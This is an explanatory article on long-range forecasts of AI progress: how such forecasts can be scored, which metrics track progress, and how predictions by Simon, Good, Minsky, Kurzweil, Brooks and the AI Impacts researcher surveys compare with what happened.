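# Long-range forecasts of AI progress and how they compare with what happened

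## What a long-range AI forecast claims and how it can be checked

A long-range forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about the state of the field ten or more years ahead. Since the 1950s, researchers have made such forecasts in lectures and questionnaires, engineers and economists have extended trends in prices and computing power, and others have written year-by-year accounts of the future. Funders, companies and governments plan around these forecasts, so their accuracy matters, but it is hard to establish. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for the track record of old long-range forecasts on many subjects and learned little about their accuracy, largely because the forecasts were written in a form that nobody could score.

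### Capability, cost and method

Forecasters of AI make three kinds of claim. A capability claim is about what AI will do. In 1964, for example, one forecaster expected automation to advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A cost claim is about what AI will cost. In the scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, the best AI agents of that year cost hundreds of dollars a month. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, later graded that passage as broadly accurate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). A method claim is about which research approach will produce the result, for instance that simulating a human brain will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.

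Claims about which method will produce AGI are the hardest to score. Nothing can refute the claim that brain simulation will produce AGI until some system counts as AGI, because until then no rival method has succeeded either. The stronger claim that AGI *requires* brain simulation is easier to refute, since one AGI built another way would disprove it. But it is no easier to confirm, because success with one method does not show that the others could not have worked.

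A forecast of which method will produce general AI is hard to score if the resulting system combines several methods. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes today's language models as the product of two stages, pretraining on text and then reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards to solve science problems or write code. If one person had forecast long ago that reinforcement learning would produce general AI, and another that learning to predict text would, both could cite the same model as proof. For anyone to be able to score it, a forecast about methods has to specify something narrower, such as whether the top system on a given test in 2035 will use wiring data from an actual brain.

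### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast has a date, a probability, a measurable event and a resolution rule, meaning a rule fixed beforehand for deciding whether the forecast came true. Muehlhauser quotes a 1972 forecast that put the carbon dioxide concentration at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check against the reading for that year. The 1964 forecast of "high-IQ machines" is harder to check because it is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests, or one that beat people at chess, would count.

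A checkable version of the 1964 forecast might have read, "There is a 60 percent chance that by 31 December 2000 a computer will have beaten the world chess champion in a match at tournament speed." Even this wording needs a rule for who counts as champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he and Anatoly Karpov held separate world titles because of a split in the chess world. If the forecast had specified the champion recognised by the international chess federation, the match would not have counted, because Karpov held that title.

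Even a precisely worded forecast can't be checked reliably without the right data. In 1980, a forecaster predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. The researchers who tried to check this found sources for some years but not for 2000 exactly, so they had to guess. AI forecasts run into similar trouble over much shorter periods. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits a January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. The prediction seemed clearly wrong after AI proved a series of theorems, but the case was more ambiguous on closer inspection.

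The part most often missing from old forecasts is the probability. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has a good record if they gave each one a 50 percent chance, but a bad record if they gave each one 90 percent. Readers cannot work out the probability from words such as "likely", because people use them for very different odds.

### The yardsticks

Most checkable claims about AI progress use one of six measures. Two of them describe what goes into a model. The first, training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Forecasters like this measure because it is a physical quantity, but companies reveal little about it. The AI Futures Project, for example, could only guess, with very wide uncertainty, whether any training run in 2025 was larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

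Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, which is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen over time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured that gain on small models by combining the published training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, matching the performance of a 10¹⁹ FLOP training run from 2025 would have taken about 44 times as much compute in 2019. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that "equal performance" has to mean equal on some measure of capability, so effective compute always depends on another measure.

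The remaining four describe outputs. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, which has only been trained to predict text, predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that came next, then average the results. Loss is also called "log-perplexity" because it is the logarithm of another measure, perplexity. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4 and a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a common measure for AI developers. Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models, all measured on one fixed dataset drawn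 from the company's own code.

Pretraining loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, and these can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecaster could therefore predict loss correctly and still be badly wrong about capability.

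A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. The research group Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means the leading models score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. A single benchmark is therefore not much use for a ten-year forecast, and the one that will matter in ten years probably does not exist yet.

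Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a capabilities index, the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on a single scale, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so an old model and a new one can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve converts an index value back into an expected score. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the spacing, so equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in ability.

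A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its software tasks and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve gives a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is a measure of task difficulty and not of how long GPT-5 could work unattended.

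METR (2026) put the error bars on its time horizon estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. A November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone forecasting a time horizon therefore has to specify the domain, the success rate and the version of the task set.

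### Scoring a probability

For a forecast with a probability attached, the usual score is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". Lower is better. Someone who gave an event 2 percent, and then saw it happen, scores (1 − 0.02)² = 0.96, close to the worst possible. Someone who gave it 25 percent scores (1 − 0.25)² = 0.56. A person who says 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

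Because the score squares the forecast's error, forecasters can expect to do best by stating the probability they actually believe. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

A single Brier score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If one of fifty events happens, a forecaster who gave each a 2 percent chance scores 0.96 on that event and 0.0004 on each of the others, an average of 0.02. A forecaster who gave each a 25 percent chance does better on the event that happened, scoring 0.56, but has a worse average of 0.07, since lower scores are better. When a scored panel misses one dramatic AI milestone, the miss counts against it, but judging how much requires the rest of the panel's forecasts.

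The average score also depends on how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser notes that weather forecasters may earn better Brier scores than people forecasting new social movements because weather is easier to forecast. The remedy is to compare the forecasts with a simple baseline scored on the same questions, such as an extension of the past trend or, where the possible answers are fixed in advance, a random guess. Long-range exercises have seldom allowed for either comparison.

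### Scoring a trajectory

A forecast that predicts a level for each year needs a different kind of check, because it is almost never exactly right, and calling it "wrong" when events run a few months late is uninformative. The AI Futures Project uses a pace multiplier, which is the observed speed of progress divided by the forecast speed, so 1 means on schedule. Forecasters write down a detailed trajectory, wait, and check whether events are following it at all. If they are, the forecasters estimate how fast, then stretch or shrink the rest of the trajectory to match.

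Suppose a forecast covers ten years, and the progress it predicted for the first five took 6.25 years. Progress was then 5 ÷ 6.25 = 0.8 times as fast as forecast. If that pace holds, the progress predicted for the remaining five years will take 5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25 years, and the end point will arrive after 12.5 years instead of ten.

Pace differs from the share of the forecast level that the world has reached. Suppose a forecaster expected a quantity to double every year, and so to grow 32-fold in five years, but it grew only 16-fold. The level is half of what the forecaster expected, but the quantity went through four years' worth of doublings in five years, so the pace is 0.8. For AI 2027, the project put the pace at roughly 0.65 in February 2026, and Lifland and colleagues put it at 0.7 to 0.9 in August.

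The weak point is the phrase "if that pace holds". Whatever slowed the first half may get worse or go away, and the multiplier can't be used to predict which. Calculating a multiplier also assumes that the world is following the forecast path at some speed, which somebody has to judge first.

### Traps in keeping score

Many long-range forecasts are not yet due, and scoring only those already resolved can mislead. A claim that something will happen by 2030 can come true before the deadline, but it can't be judged false until the deadline passes. Suppose a forecaster makes ten such claims, each at 70 percent, and three have come true by 2026. The forecaster's Brier score on those three is 0.09, which is excellent. If the other seven then fail, the final average is 0.37, worse than the 0.25 earned by saying 50 percent throughout. Sceptical forecasts have the opposite problem, since "no machine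 will do this by 2030" can be proved wrong early but not proved right early. An honest scorecard therefore lists unresolved forecasts separately. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year review of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of that name, marks its forecast of AGI by 2027 as "open" and its forecast of superintelligence in the 2030s as "pending".

Famous forecasts are a poor sample. Muehlhauser observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes, with believers listing a few forecasts that look prescient and doubters listing a few that failed badly. Both lists can be accurate, but neither includes the full set of forecasts from which the examples were picked. The only protection against this selection is to decide which forecasts to include before looking at how they turned out.

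Forecasters also change milestones after the fact, and not only to save face. Between publishing AI 2027 and first grading it in February 2026, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up software research when the scenario began. In the August regrading, Lifland and colleagues dropped the old benchmark and compute predictions for 2025 and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure public attention to AI. They disclosed all of this, and each change is defensible, but some of the rise from February's figure may come from the changed list of predictions rather than faster progress.

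The last trap is to count one mistake or success many times. Of the 15 quantitative predictions in the first grading of AI 2027, seven concerned compute. A plain average over all 15 gave a pace of 0.75, while averaging within categories first gave about 0.6 to 0.65. The project preferred the lower figure because compute would otherwise have dominated. Benchmarks overlap too. Epoch AI compared 17 of them and found that the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of the same models was 0.73, and 0.68 even when the benchmarks came from different categories. If the errors in ten benchmark forecasts had a correlation of 0.73, their average would carry about as much information as 1.3 independent forecasts. Agreement between measures can also mislead. The capabilities index and the time horizon both show an acceleration in 2024, but *General capability* suggests that a shared flaw in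 measurement could account for it.

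## The archive of expert predictions since the 1950s

Several founders of AI predicted when machines would be as capable as people, and most of the dates they gave passed decades ago without such a machine. In the original texts, some of the famous predictions came with conditions or ranges, and one may be a journalist's invention. The texts therefore support a milder conclusion than the one people often draw, that long-range AI forecasts are worthless.

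### The founders' dates

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI researcher, addressed a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The published text, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found beautiful. It also predicted that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs. According to AGIRecord, a website that logs AI forecasts, the best chess programs of 1968 were still well below master level. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so the chess milestone took about four times as long as predicted.

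In the same lecture, Simon and Newell made the broader claim that machines would come to handle the whole range of problems that people can, but they gave no date more specific than "a visible future". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), however, reads the lecture as a forecast for about ten years ahead, and judges that the world was still some distance from it 60 years later.

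Simon's other famous prediction was that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". It is usually dated to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016) traced it to 1960 in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*. The prediction was therefore for 1980, and machines could not do all human work by then.

The mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts are the most instructive because he kept revising them. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant roughly 1972 to 1989. This assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would be built in the twentieth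 century. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates have passed, and the twentieth century ended without such a machine. If "more probable than not" meant 60 percent, the 1965 forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, moderately worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He did not say how long a generation was, but if it was 30 years, the forecast came due in 1997 and failed. In 1961 he had said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". This had not happened when Minsky died in 2016, but because he said only that it "may" happen, the prediction could not be proved wrong.

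*Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge knew the joke that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so he added fixed dates: he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His notes for a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*, kept those dates and described the event as the arrival of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". No system fitted that description in December 2026. Vinge was right that it would not come before 2005, and four years remain until 2030. His forecast has already held up better than some narrower ones, such as the neuroscientist Henry Markram's 2009 forecast of a simulated human brain within ten years.

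### How widespread the optimism was

Muehlhauser investigated AI timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy and concluded from the original sources that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people exaggerate it. The usual story is that AI researchers in general expected human-level machines within a couple of decades, were humiliated, and then repeated the mistake in the 1980s.

One of Muehlhauser's examples is Simon's line about "any work". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because in the same passage Simon argued that people would keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as driving earth-moving equipment and providing services that need face-to-face contact. This defence seems only half right. Comparative advantage explains who would be employed, and it can be cheaper to leave a job to a person even when a machine is technically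 able to do it. Simon's claim was about what machines would be able to do, and it failed.

The best-known quotation attributed to Minsky is more doubtful. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Another researcher who had spent time with Darrach said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context, and the article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong. Minsky later recalled favouring a much wider range, "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing it before 1981. It is therefore unclear what Minsky believed in 1970, and the quotation should not count as a failed forecast, though his 1967 prediction should.

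There were also prominent sceptics. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. John Pierce of Bell Labs remained sceptical after John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, told him at a 1961 panel that his picture of computing was out of date. When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually read, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Most early papers in the field gave no date, and people who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. No one ran a survey until 1972, when 42 percent of the computer scientists who answered put human-level machines more than 50 years away.

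A second wave of commercial hype about AI came in the 1980s, mostly about expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules in a narrow field such as configuring computer orders. Few failed forecasts of general AI came with it. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated from trends in computing power, and two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

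Muehlhauser guesses that with 40 hours of study in the 1960s he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that this is hard to know now that he has seen how the next 50 years went.

### Counting the predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950 to see what forecasters typically said. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range.

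Research on expert judgement gave reasons to expect these predictions to be poor. It finds that experts do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, as when a weather forecaster learns every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. People predicting the arrival of human-level AI had no earlier case to learn from.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, given by 21 of 62 supposed experts (34 percent) and 13 of 33 supposed non-experts (39 percent). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. They also found little support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell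 within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. An expert who gave an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the figures for four groups. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates for the same groups, from predictions made since 2000.

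| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

Predictions by futurists and outsiders differ by seventy years. The insiders aren't necessarily right, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose it as a career, and a prediction of AI in 20 years is easier to publish than one of AI in 200. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guessed that selecting optimistic people shifts the median prediction by about two decades, and that relying on voluntary statements shifts it by less than one decade.

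The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in an edited version of the database came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew each other in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

The cluster around twenty years remained after the correction, except among outsiders. It does not prove that forecasters always say "twenty years" whatever the evidence, though AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* does show that people before and after 2000 left similar amounts of time until AI. Six predictions from before 1980 were probably shorter. The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly any of the longer predictions had fallen due by 2012. A forecaster who always says "twenty years" will also be right eventually, and a prediction made in 2012 for 2032 cannot yet be called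 wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala's most useful idea may be their distinction between grind and insight. Grind is steady work by many people, and its results are fairly predictable. Their model case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Insight is a new idea, and nobody knows when it will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, because mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be solved. They argued that anyone who forecasts AI from the growth of computing power has to show that no new insights are needed, and that most forecasters had not shown this.

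In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). This blurs the distinction between insight and grind, because if a large investment in general-purpose models can produce this kind of insight, then some insights are partly a matter of grind. That still doesn't mean anyone could have predicted the year. The proof also fulfills Simon and Newell's theorem prediction, on any reasonable reading of "important", at most 59 years late.

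### Kurzweil's scorecard

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, is one of the few forecasters who made enough dated predictions to calculate an accuracy rate. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers online to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. One volunteer rated all 172. Another organiser recruited a second group through Youtopia, a volunteering site.

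Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements. Of the 46 volunteers, 34 sent in judgements, and 24 of those judged the full list. He asked them to judge the world as it was in 2019, which mattered because some predictions about remote meetings and teaching were wrong for that year but soon came true because of the pandemic.

| Who judged | Statements about | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
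|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 65% |

Kurzweil's own count for 2009 was far higher. He counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one version and 127 of 147, or 86 percent, in another. Armstrong called him an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment.

The drop in accuracy from 2009 to 2019 fits the idea that forecasting twenty years ahead is harder than forecasting ten, but the two lists also differ in subject. Many of the 2019 statements were about virtual reality. All the assessors who judged them agreed that five statements were false, including that phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images and that a convincing artificial sense of touch is widely available. The predictions about software were more accurate. One reader of the results noticed that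 speech recognition and translation apps had arrived only in the few years before the deadline, and doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted them by extending the methods of the time.

Kurzweil's best-known forecast, which he has repeated consistently, is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. Whether this has already happened depends on the rules. Alan Turing imagined five-minute conversations, and in 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment of that length in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's public bet on the forecast, against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, requires two-hour interviews with each judge, so a short chat cannot settle it. With three years left, the forecast still looks much safer than it did in 1999,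 when many AI researchers thought it far too early.

### A sceptic's record

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, wanted to correct this sort of optimism. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He gave most items a "no earlier than" date, some a "by" date, and marked a few "not in my lifetime".

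In his eighth review, Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, found that the predictions had held up pretty well and that he had, if anything, been a little too optimistic. His best hit was that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from ideas already in print in 2018. He counts large language models, which took off with the public in 2023 and rest on a paper from 2017. He had no idea it would be language models. (They are also a form of deep learning, so a strict judge could refuse him the point.)

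The clearest miss Brooks admits is his prediction that deployed products would include a conversational agent with long-term memory by 2025. He may be judging himself too harshly. ChatGPT has been able to carry saved details between conversations since 2024, although Brooks wants something closer to a person's memory of events.

Whether Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis failed depends on what counts as driverless. He predicted that no driverless service in a major American city would take passengers between arbitrary points before 2032. Google's sister company Waymo had a service that, in his words, "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco about eight years early. He does not count it, because remote staff help the cars out of trouble. A power cut in December 2025 supports his view, since so many Waymo cars needed staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that they blocked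 junctions. But most passengers would probably say that the prediction had failed. By the same strict standard, Brooks finds that none of 18 predictions by car and technology executives due by 2025 has come true.

In the summer of 2026, Brooks closed seven of his predictions early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He kept to his forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028, this time counting services with remote operators. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026, so even if it met that target, it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. He also ruled out robots that help frail people with several daily tasks, and robots that carry parcels from a van into a house, before 2028, because nobody had convincingly demonstrated either. Nineteen predictions remain open, five of them marked "not in my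 lifetime".

Other parts of the record became outdated during 2026. Brooks had expected space tourists to be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, but in January Blue Origin paused its flights for two years, and its only rival was still building new vehicles. In his January scorecard, Brooks wrote that language models produce something that sounds like an answer, that more training doesn't necessarily make them better, and that coding assistants were real progress in a "narrow" field. That account dated quickly, as models were proving famous theorems by November. His forecast for the decade to 2036, that the important work will go into mechanisms that keep language models in check, has held up better, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in a language that let a computer check every step.

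Brooks's success rate cannot be compared with Kurzweil's, because a "no earlier than" date counts as correct even if the event never happens. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American sales before 2027. In 2025 they had less than 8.5 percent, so the forecast counts as correct, although he now calls it "probably wildly optimistic". Only his "by" dates can be marked wrong for being too early, and he gave few of those.

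### Why assessors disagree

Accuracy ratings for forecasts about other technologies vary just as widely. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and rated them quite accurate. Weapons take decades to develop and then stay in service for decades, which may make them easier to foresee than AI. In 2022, the forecasting consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by three science-fiction writers and, excluding ambiguous cases, found about 47 percent of Arthur C. Clarke's correct, 44 percent of Isaac Asimov's and 32 percent of Robert Heinlein's. The software engineer Dan Luu, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), put Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7 percent.

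Part of the gap comes from how assessors treat near misses. Armstrong's volunteers rated 12 percent of the 2019 statements true and another 12 percent weakly true, so the score is 12 or 24 percent depending on whether "weakly true" counts. Counting the weakly true statements and dropping undecided answers raises the score to about 27 percent.

Another part comes from how a passage is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009 for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong lists these as two statements, and one assessor marked the first false and the second true. The passage therefore scores 50 percent, even though its only bold claim failed. It would score zero if every part had to be right.

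Assessors also disagree about how to score predictions that come true late. Some of Kurzweil's defenders think it unfair to mark a prediction wrong if it came true two or three years after its date. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil took up forecasting because he believed that technology businesses fail mostly through bad timing. Forecasts meant to help with timing should lose marks for being a few years late.

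The percentage of predictions that came true doesn't measure how hard they were to make. The prediction for 2019 that assessors rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defends it because many people in 1999 expected utopian change, but it was much easier to make than the prediction of translation apps. One reader of his first assessment suggested measuring difficulty by having ordinary people mark in advance which of a futurist's predictions they agree with, then checking ten years later how much better the futurist did.

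## Researcher surveys and scored forecasting panels

Most recorded expert predictions come from people who chose to make them. Surveys reduce this selection bias by asking everyone on a list the same question, including researchers who would never have volunteered a date. Forecasting tournaments also score the answers, so they can show whether AI specialists forecast AI any better than skilled general forecasters.

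### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI is likely to develop, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It writes to every author it can reach who has published recently at certain leading venues. The first two surveys used two conferences, and the 2023 survey used six venues. About 20,000 people were invited in 2023, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey.

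The main question is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a milestone AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to consider what is feasible whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Reaching this milestone is harder than matching people at intellectual work, because "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing, and the machines must also be cheaper.

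Each respondent gives three points, each pairing a year with the probability that the milestone will arrive by then. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to these points to estimate that person's probability for every other year. They then average all the respondents' curves, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. People usually call this date the median, although it is not the date that the middle respondent gave.

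| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The larger pool of respondents does not seem to explain the jump, since Grace and colleagues found that adding venues made no notable difference to opinion. Expectations for particular tasks barely changed. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. This is partly because a long wait has more room to shrink than a short one, but ChatGPT also seems to have changed researchers' general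 outlook more than their view of any given task.

Most of the people invited in 2023 did not answer, and they may think differently from those who did. To limit this problem, AI Impacts paid respondents and kept the invitation vague. It also looked up demographic details for many non-respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, people who took their first degree in Asia were only 84 percent as likely as the average invitee to respond. Respondents from that group expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Demographic details don't show what the non-respondents believe, however. AI Impacts recommends treating the survey's dates as rough estimates.

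### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts also asked a smaller group when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the last column of the table shows their answers. In 2023 the dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than sixty years in the two earlier waves. This is surprising, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expected the world to have AI that was better at everything and then leave it unused for several generations.

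Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest some possible causes. Before the occupations question, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Also, only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Some people may have answered the occupations question as if it were about adoption, although the wording rules this out. Even a review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes the question as requiring economic deployment.

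Forecasts also depend on how respondents are asked to express their uncertainty. AI Impacts asks half of them for the probability that a milestone will arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. It asks the other half for the years in which the probability will reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. In 2023, the 50 percent date for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away under the first version and 17 years away under the second. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts weights them equally.

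Phrasing alone therefore moved the date by 17 years, more than the 13-year shift between waves. The 13-year shift is still real, because both waves used the same mixture of phrasings, and even the slower version in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the combined figure in 2022. But a single year such as 2047 is too precise. The date of 2116 for occupations is even less reliable because it lies 93 years after the survey. For respondents who gave probabilities only for the next 50 years or so, it depends on extending a fitted curve well beyond their answers.

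In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and combined the two questions. The combined forecast gave a 20 percent chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This 55-year range describes what the respondents said better than a single date does.

### An open problem in mathematics

Nobody can yet score the dates forecast for human-level AI, but AI Impacts also asks about dozens of narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts have resolved. In 2016, respondents expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026. Chatbots could do so by 2023, at least three years earlier than expected, which is not an unreasonable error for a ten-year forecast.

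The forecasts about mathematics were far less accurate. In the 2023 wave, respondents gave dates for 39 tasks. They expected AI to take longest, 27 years (until 2050), to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. They expected it to take 22 years to produce theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal.

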